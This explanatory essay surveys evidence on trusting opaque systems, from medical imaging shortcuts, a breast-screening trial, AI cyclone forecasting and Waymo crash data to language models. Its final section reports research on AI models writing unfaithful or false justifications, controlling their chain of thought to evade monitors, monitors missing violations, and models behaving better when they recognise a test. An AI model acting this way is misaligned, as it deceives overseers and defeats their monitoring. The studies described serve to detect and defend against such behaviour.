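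People can also decide whether to trust a system from its results, without an explanation. Several older experiments, all with small classifiers, compared how accuracy and explanations affect trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested systems at three levels of accuracy, ranging from 3% to 97%. A less accurate system never earned a higher trust score than a more accurate one, whatever its explanations were like. Poor explanations didn't seem to bother users of the most accurate systems, whose self-reported trust averaged 2.7 whether the explanations matched the classifier closely or not.

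People don't always respond sensibly to a machine's stated accuracy. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants decided whether reviews were deceptive. Telling them how accurate the machine was increased their trust in it, even when the stated figure was 50%, no better than a coin toss. Restating that figure as a frequency removed almost all of the effect. A later experiment on deception, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), found that guidelines and a statement of accuracy did not significantly increase trust.

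Watching accuracy change doesn't always affect trust either. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) showed participants an image-detection system that got better, got worse or stayed the same, and found no significant effect on their trust in it. People who had corrected the system's errors trusted it less in all three cases. These studies differ too much to give a single rule for how a score affects trust, but they give little reason to assume that people will weigh a published test result correctly.

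### From known results to new tasks

Even someone who weighs a score correctly has to decide which new tasks it applies to. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make that decision. They point out that a general-purpose model's success in use depends on which questions people give it:

accuracy in use = Σ h(x) × t(x)

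where h(x) is the share of use that goes to question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not.

A better model can therefore do worse. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users see that A is limited, give it only arithmetic, and get 100% correct answers. They see B solve a hard calculus problem and assume it can do the easier ones, which would be a reasonable inference about a human mathematician. So they give B equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, and it gets 67% right, although it can answer everything A can and more.

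To measure such inferences, the team asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and asked again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The team then used an algorithm to look for pairs that would change the estimate, and collected 18,972 responses across 79 tasks. The changes in people's estimates were regular enough for a small language model to predict them.

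Vafa and colleagues used that pattern to predict which questions people would give to real models. Larger models did better when mistakes did little harm, but more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse when mistakes were serious, because a few good answers made people too confident about the rest. Those models are now old, and the participants judged an unnamed model from a single answer, so regular users may well have learned to judge models more accurately. But the problem arises whenever a system, however capable, fails at questions that people consider easier than ones it gets right.

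A statistical model can make the extrapolation instead. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe a method that works as follows:

1. A language model rates each test question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more.
2. The system under study answers the questions. Its successes and failures at each level give it an ability score on every scale.
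3. A simple predictor learns from these results which combinations of demands the system can handle.
4. For a new question, the language model rates the demands, and the predictor estimates the chance of success.

In their example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The system will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is only 2. An average score across a whole test can't predict the result on a single question in this way.

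The team tested the method on 15 language models, using 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. It predicted success on individual questions better than methods based on the question's text, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks it hadn't seen. That is encouraging, because test scores are least informative on unfamiliar tasks. But outperforming other methods doesn't make it reliable enough for a critical decision.

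The method needs no access to the system's internals, but it does need questions with known answers. Nearly all the other experiments here also needed them, and used systems that were no better than the best people at the task. Participants who doubted the AI could rely on their own judgement of a beer review or an apartment. Someone supervising a superhuman system often can't, so they may catch even fewer of its errors. They might also gain more from a good explanation, since they have more to learn from it, but these experiments didn't test that.

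The 18 scales also describe what makes a question hard in terms that people chose. Moving the coin in CoinRun doesn't make a level much harder for a person, so scales like these would have given little warning that the agent would run past it. Someone would have to discover the weakness before they could add a scale for it. By contrast, the researchers could see the apartment formula's problem with bathrooms before testing it on any three-bathroom apartment.

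## Opaque systems in use: medicine, weather and driving

Hospitals, weather centres and taxi companies already use systems whose workings nobody can fully explain. Patients, storms and streets vary by place and year, so these systems' records show how well good test results carry over to new conditions.

### Shortcuts in medical images

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no stable link to it elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a shortcut that Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019. A neural network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The marks were a good clue in the training images because they recorded a doctor's judgement. But a clinic would use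 the network to help make that judgement, so the lesion might not be marked yet.

More test images from the same clinics wouldn't expose the problem, because they would have ink on them too. A network that ignored the ink would probably score lower on them than one that relied on it.

Networks that read chest X-rays have a similar problem. In 2018 Zech and colleagues reported that networks trained to find pneumonia could also tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common at some of the hospitals than at others, so recognising the hospital helped with the diagnosis. In 2021 DeGrave and colleagues found that networks for detecting COVID-19 used clues such as text markers near the edge of the image.

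A program can appear to detect pneumonia just by recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose 30 of 100 X-rays from hospital A show pneumonia, but only 2 of 100 from hospital B. A program that flags every image from A catches 30 of the 32 cases and correctly clears 98 of the 168 patients without pneumonia. It would be useless at a third hospital because it uses no information about anyone's lungs.

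A system can also do badly at a new hospital even when no one has found it relying on a shortcut. Epic, which makes software for patient records, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 study, Wong and colleagues tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It separated patients with sepsis from the rest much less well than Epic had reported, missing most cases while still raising many alerts. Epic kept the formula private, so hospitals couldn't inspect it before relying on it.

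These studies are evidence about how well a system's test scores predict its performance in new places. That matters for superhuman systems too, although none of the studies showed a system outperforming specialists.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

If the training data reward a shortcut, retraining the network will usually produce the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues studied a different problem, which they call underspecification. A training process is underspecified when it could produce many models that do about equally well on the usual test, so which one the developers get depends on arbitrary choices.

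Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. The number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = β × I × S/N − I/D

where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, N is the population, β measures how fast the disease spreads, and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early on nearly everyone can still catch it, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes

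dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

Early case counts therefore show only the difference β − 1/D. For example, the invented values β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give 0.2, so they fit the early data equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 5%. Knowing how long patients remain infectious would help distinguish them, but more precise early counts wouldn't.

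The team then looked for the same thing in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated images.

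They also trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, and tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on those 287 images than on the standard test of 3,712, and the smaller sample could not explain the difference. Two copies had nearly identical calibration (how well their stated probabilities match the real frequencies) on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A similar experiment with skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of that difference.

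A hospital that carefully tests one copy therefore learns less than it might think about the next copy, even if the developer retrains it on the same data. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests that match the conditions of use, such as images from every camera a clinic owns. They add that choosing more robust models needn't reduce accuracy on the usual test, because models with equal scores can differ in robustness.

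Comparing copies of a model can also provide a warning without explaining how the model works. Pairs of the image classifiers disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs but on 50.9% of photographs showing the same kinds of objects in unusual settings. A user who sees disagreement rise has reason to suspect that conditions have changed. But comparison won't catch a shortcut that every copy has learned, such as responding to the ink, because the copies would still agree.

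### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known case for readable models comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. The researchers trained several kinds of model on past records, and a neural network was the most accurate. Another method, which produced readable rules, learned from the same records that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

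Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the pneumonia patients with asthma in the records did have a below-average death rate, because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there helped them survive.

Suppose, with invented figures, that pneumonia kills 10% of typical patients, 20% of asthma patients who get ordinary care and 5% of asthma patients who get intensive care. If every asthma patient goes to intensive care, their recorded death rate is 5%, and a model that predicts 5% is right. The model becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who can go home. Asthma patients would then lose the treatment that made them low-risk, and at least 20% of them might die.

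Learning this pattern would have improved the neural network's test results on further records, because those patients received the same care. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they didn't know what other patterns of this kind the network had learned, so they decided not to use it.

In 2015 Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original project, and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

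log odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + a few terms for pairs of features

Each f is a curve or a small table that a doctor can look at. The model was about as accurate as the best opaque methods tested. It showed the asthma effect again, along with similar effects for patients with a history of heart disease or chest pain. Experts could correct a term they knew to be wrong without changing the others. Deleting asthma from an opaque network's inputs might not work, because the network could partly infer it from the patient's other data.

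This case is strong evidence that reading a model can reveal a fault that would raise its score on an ordinary test. But doctors had to identify the asthma rule as a mistake, and they could do so because they already knew the right answer. If a model is better than every doctor, a strange rule could be a discovery or an error, and nobody may know which. The neural network also never went into use, so nobody knows how much harm it would have done or how it would have compared with doctors deciding on their own.

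### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

A randomised trial avoids part of the pneumonia problem because it measures what happens when people act on the system's output. MASAI, the first such trial of AI software in a breast screening programme, assigned women in Sweden's public programme either to standard reading, in which two radiologists examine each X-ray, or to reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sorted the examinations and then helped the radiologists read them. It scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

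The first analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives detection rates of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The ratio was 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.5, so the researchers reported only that detection hadn't fallen. Doctors recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group for further tests and 2.0% in the other group, and 1.5% in each group had a false alarm.

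Later results were clearer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 people with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. With AI, the radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have made the patient ill. The panel thinks these extra cancers mattered, since most were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. That's encouraging, but it doesn't rule out overdiagnosis, because some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to cause harm.

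A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Some of these are cancers that the screening missed. There were 12% fewer in the AI group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The trial had a non-inferiority design, which aims to show that AI-supported screening is not worse by more than an agreed margin. It is good evidence that less reading didn't lead to many more missed cancers, and weaker evidence that interval cancers fell. The panel also reports a significant 6.7% rise in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, with a specificity of 98.5%.

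Radiologists with AI outperformed pairs of radiologists without it at detection. The trial didn't test the program alone, so it doesn't show that the program reads X-rays better than radiologists do. Nor did the trial require anyone to explain the program's scores, much as regulators approve some drugs without knowing how the drugs work.

The results apply most directly to the version the trial used, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past examinations. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the trial's rule, the update would send more of these cancers to a second radiologist. The figures for interval cancers barely changed, at 45.0% and 44.5%. This update looks like an improvement, but the evidence comes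 from past examinations rather than a new trial. A clinic with different scanners or patients also has to check that the results apply there.

### Forecasting storms stronger than any in the training data

Researchers usually can't be sure whether a case is new to a system. Weather models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can remove certain storms from the training data and retrain the model. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. FourCastNet is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. Researchers feed each result back in to forecast further ahead, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps.

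The team trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, using the years 1979 to 2015. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They then trained five versions:

- One used all the data.
- One left out every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data.
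- One left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms.
- Two left out strong storms from only one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

The third version was a control to check whether having less data was enough to cause failure. The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting points, which made 25 networks. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, which they treated as Category 5.

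The networks that had trained on strong storms forecast them fairly well, though they tended to make them too weak. The networks trained without strong storms failed to forecast them. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts showed the storm weakening at first and then recovering slowly, with pressure staying above 980 hectopascals for five days. Lee's winds actually increased by 85 miles an hour in a single day. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in their training data, these networks weakened it towards the range they had trained on.

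Nothing in the forecast indicated a problem. The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the storms' paths, so someone choosing a model by its usual scores would have had no reason to avoid them.

Some skill did carry over between oceans, where tropical cyclones develop by the same process. Networks trained without strong storms from one region still predicted that its Category 5 storms would strengthen, often to pressures well below 970 hectopascals. In 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full dataset. Training on strong storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure, didn't help. Those storms mainly depend on temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat that condensing water releases.

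The team tested whether the networks failed because they had not learned how forces balance in a cyclone. In a real cyclone, the pull of the low pressure nearly balances the forces from the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. Near the storm's centre, the networks' forecasts violated this balance, but forecasts from networks trained on all the data violated it about as badly and still predicted the storms' growth. The missing examples are therefore a more likely cause of the failure.

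The design shows the cause of the failure unusually clearly, but only for one network and one kind of extreme. The researchers expect other models to share the limitation because they learn in a similar way. That is plausible, but this experiment didn't test it.

### Newer models and other extremes

More recent models have done much better on tropical cyclones in general. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three of them with the physics-based system of the European weather centre, ECMWF. Each system produces about 50 forecasts of each storm, and the spread among them shows how uncertain the outcome is. The team scored each system on how much probability its forecasts gave to the places the storm actually went.

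FGN, from Google DeepMind, outscored ECMWF's system on about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. Its average advantage was equivalent to giving the storms' true positions roughly two and a half times the probability density that ECMWF's system did. The learned models also led by more near cyclones than across the globe, so their good average scores didn't mask a weakness there.

But FGN and GenCast, another DeepMind model, underestimated peak winds, while ECMWF's system was closer. Both models had first trained on ERA5, which makes cyclone winds too weak, and later training on ECMWF's more detailed data didn't remove the bias. The study doesn't contradict the withheld-storm result, because these models had trained on decades of data that included strong cyclones.

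Other researchers have found weaknesses in AI forecasts of rare weather. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, a Chinese AI model, predicted the paths of cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on storms that turned abruptly. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues whose title states that physics-based models outperform AI on record-breaking extremes.

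All these studies compare AI with other models rather than with people. According to an opinion piece in the Miami Herald, DeepMind's model beat the official forecasts made by human forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center in the 2025 Atlantic season. That suggests the model is better than expert forecasters at this task, but the evidence covers only one season in one ocean.

ECMWF has run a learned model alongside its physics-based one since 2025. This is more useful than running two copies of the learned model, because the two kinds of model have different weaknesses. A physics-based model uses equations that also hold for storms nobody has recorded, so a large disagreement about an approaching storm gives forecasters a reason to be careful. The learned models aren't independent of the physics-based ones, though. Those that Chalumeau and colleagues tested were trained on data that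 physics-based models had helped to produce.

Hassanzadeh's group is trying to combine AI and physics-based models more closely, through a feedback loop intended to improve forecasts of rare events (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In their cyclone paper, Sun and colleagues suggest using fast AI forecasts to pick out the physics simulations most likely to develop into extreme storms, then adding those storms to the AI's training data.

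### Waymo's driving record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with no driver, and its driving software relies heavily on neural networks. Its own analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five American cities up to the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. That is about 3 of these more serious crashes, where the company would expect 58 from human drivers. Such a small count could be low by chance, and the underlying rate might be as high as 9 crashes over that distance, which would still be an 85% reduction.

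The company takes human crash rates from police records for the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury-crash rate, because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The company doesn't apply the correction to the serious-injury figure.

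The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did a separate study. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* says the study found 81% fewer injury crashes over 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The two studies' results differ more within individual cities. The IIHS figures below come from Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

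| City | Driverless miles in Waymo's analysis | Injury crashes, compared with people (Waymo) | Police-reportable crashes, compared with people (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 million | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | −87% | not included |

The columns count different crashes over different periods, and the IIHS had few miles from Austin. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar everywhere, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rate it compares this with is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so most of the difference between Waymo's percentages for the cities comes from the human estimates.

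Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the result mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, partly addressed this objection in an insurance study that compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims. Emergency braking mainly prevents front-to-rear crashes, which made up fewer than half of the injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided.

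There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars outperform the average driver on these streets. But that average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the evidence doesn't establish superhuman performance in the sense of beating the best people. A direct comparison with sober, attentive drivers or with taxi drivers would need mileage figures for those groups, and Waymo notes that none are public.

Waymo's crash record also combines results from many versions of the software, and people at Waymo can advise a car in an unusual situation. Such advice is a sensible way to handle unfamiliar cases, but it means that the crash rate doesn't measure how the software would perform without help.

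### Rare crashes and new cities

Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough for the result to be statistically significant. RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the ordinary American death rate, and Waymo's mileage is close to that. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report, describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car. Counting that death, whoever was at fault, raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. City streets also have a different death rate from the national average that RAND used.

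New cities give some evidence about changed conditions. Atlanta has the fewest miles of the five, and its injury rate is in line with the others. The cars have had no serious-injury crashes there, but an ordinary driver would average only about two over that distance and would have none about 15% of the time. Clubic reports that Waymo operates in 15 cities, so most of them aren't in the analysis. The company also decides where and when to expand, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Good results in Atlanta are therefore evidence about the next city Waymo considers suitable, rather than about an arbitrary one.

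Running self-driving cars on public roads can expose problems before they cause crashes. In May 2026 Waymo stopped driving on freeways in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites, although federal data listed no crash in Phoenix related to freeway construction. Road use also reveals problems that injury counts leave out. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told journalists that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down rare failures, minor incidents and traffic jams. The president of the IIHS, whose own study favours Waymo, warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

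More driving in these cities won't show how the cars handle heavy snow, because none of the cities gets much of it. Companies can use simulation to test rare events. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. But these were crashes that human drivers had, so the test provides little evidence about mistakes that only a machine would make.

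Withholding cases from training, as Sun and colleagues did with cyclones, is a more demanding test. A developer could remove all driving in heavy rain from the training data, retrain the system and test it in heavy rain. Retraining takes a lot of computing time, since each FourCastNet network took about a week on four processors, and outsiders can't do it without the data and the training code. The test also needs recordings of the withheld conditions, so a developer with no footage of snow couldn't use it to find out how the cars would drive in snow.

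## Language models: stated reasoning and behaviour under test

Unlike chess programs and driving software, a language model will explain any answer on request, and many now write out pages of reasoning before they answer. Language models may also notice that someone is testing them, which no Go program does. People might learn things from the stated reasons that they can't learn from test scores, but if a model recognises a test, its scores could be misleading.

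### Planting a hint

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer. It is faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the answer. Reading the text can't show whether it is faithful, so researchers add something to the prompt to influence the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, or suggested an answer in the prompt. The models chose the favoured answer more often, but their explanations gave other reasons.

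In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a version of this test on models trained to write long chains of thought. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated it on 12 models that anyone can download. The test works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
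3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

If a hint changes 100 answers and 40 of their chains of thought acknowledge it, the rate is 40%. Cases where the hint didn't change the answer don't count, because there was no effect to acknowledge.

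Anthropic's team found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The team then rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints. The models used the hints more, but Young reports that they mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answer, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report.

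Young's own rates are higher. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 switched answers, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference, but the kind of hint mattered a lot. Models acknowledged a hint presented as coming from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a hint that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time.

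DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the hints were blunter, that the model may have changed, and that the new study had a looser standard for acknowledgement. The standard alone can change the results substantially. Young scored every case twice, once with a language model as judge and once with a method that first searched for telltale phrases. For hints about a professor's opinion, the judge rated 53.9% of the chains of thought as faithful, while the second method rated 97.3% as faithful. A model can mention the professor and then write as though it had reached the professor's answer independently. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without its scoring rule, and comparing models within one study is safer than comparing them across studies.

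Whether people see the hint acknowledged also depends on which text they can read. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers.

Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a question might ask for the best material for a pan handle and include a hint that the answer is wood. The model may write that a handle should stay cool, that wood conducts heat poorly, and that the answer is therefore wood. The hint steered these steps, but they may still have produced the answer. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures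 of faithfulness. The experiments used small models, so the share may differ for larger ones. The objection seems right about what "faithful" should mean, but it offers little reassurance about safety. Someone who reads the model's reasoning about pan handles still doesn't learn about the hint, and would wrongly expect the same answer without it.

### A sum done one way and described another

The hint test shows when an explanation leaves something out, but an explanation can also describe the wrong method. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a case of this in 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, added 36 and 59 by following which internal features activated which others. One path estimated the approximate sum while a parallel path calculated its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model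 how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry the 1.

The model probably learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contained many explanations of how to carry the 1, but training never required it to report its own calculation accurately. The answer was right and the school method is valid, so neither an arithmetic test nor a check of the explanation's logic would have revealed that the explanation didn't match the calculation.

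But the model produced this explanation after its answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model uses it as input while generating the rest, so the text can be part of the calculation.

### Reading the reasoning for signs of trouble

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text it writes, which limits how much it can work out in one go. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and use them in the next step. Overseers can read this written reasoning, called a chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers monitor it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, alongside other safety methods. They warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor this reasoning might not last.

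The monitor, usually another language model, doesn't need the chain of thought to be completely faithful. The monitored model can leave out half of what influenced it and still mention deleting someone's files, which the monitor can flag. Monitoring would become less useful if models could do harder tasks without writing anything down, or if they gained more control over what they wrote.

The second possibility looked remote in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test in which a model solves a problem while following a rule about its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. The 13 models in the study had success rates between 0.1% and about 15.4%, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*.

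Six months later, on 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an account of the model's safety tests, reports how often each model followed rules about its chain of thought. Longer chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length. Among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. Its chain of thought described a sunlit desk with a mug on it, and it then gave the right answer.

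OpenAI also measured monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can detect what it is looking for, such as cheating. The score multiplies two rates:

score = share of real cases flagged × share of other cases cleared

A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it never clears a case. One that flags 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72.

When the monitor had only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The difference narrowed when Astra wrote more, but remained in some cases. In one health test, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but even its longer chains of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. Monitors did better with Astra than with Sol when given only actions, but generally did worse when given everything.

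OpenAI points out that much of its evidence comes from tests in which Astra was told to avoid detection, and that it found no sign of Astra hiding necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. It also found that Astra broke fewer rules than Sol overall. This is limited reassurance because in its largest comparison, on internal coding tasks, OpenAI judged misconduct by reading the chain of thought. If a model's chain of thought reveals less, OpenAI will find less misconduct this way even if the model's behaviour is no better.

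Later reports have similar findings. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) found that models which are better at predicting text can do more without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports a further decline in some tests.

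The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026), which reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved, without written steps, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and solving maths problems is not the same as planning sabotage, but the results suggest how much a model could now work out before it writes anything a monitor can read.

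Giving a monitor more to read can even make it miss more violations. Exame describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records where GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's card gives neither the number of records nor a reason. The chain of thought may have led the monitor to accept violations it would otherwise have flagged, much as explanations led people in Bansal's experiments to accept bad advice. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. In other studies, monitors that read the chain of thought caught problems they missed when they saw only actions, so 51% isn't a general rate.

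### When a model recognises a test

People can judge a model by what it does instead of what it writes, but good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the model can tell tests from ordinary use. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected emissions tests and made the engines run more cleanly during them, so repeating the same test would have produced the same false result.

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which it does with probability r, and misbehaves in a share m of the cases it takes to be real. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing n of them is

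[1 − (1 − r) × m]^n

If r is 1, the model passes every test, so a clean record can't distinguish it from a model that always behaves well. If the model recognises only some tests, repeated testing can still expose it. With r = 0.9 and m = 0.5, it passes a single test 95% of the time, but its chance of passing 100 in a row is below 1%. With r = 0.99 and m = 0.05, however, it would pass 1,000 in a row about 61% of the time. If all the tests share the same giveaway, they aren't independent, and even a long series may provide no more evidence than one test.

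Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the model's chain of thought mentions the possibility of a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that this rate had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. They also found evidence that believing they were in a test made models act covertly less often.

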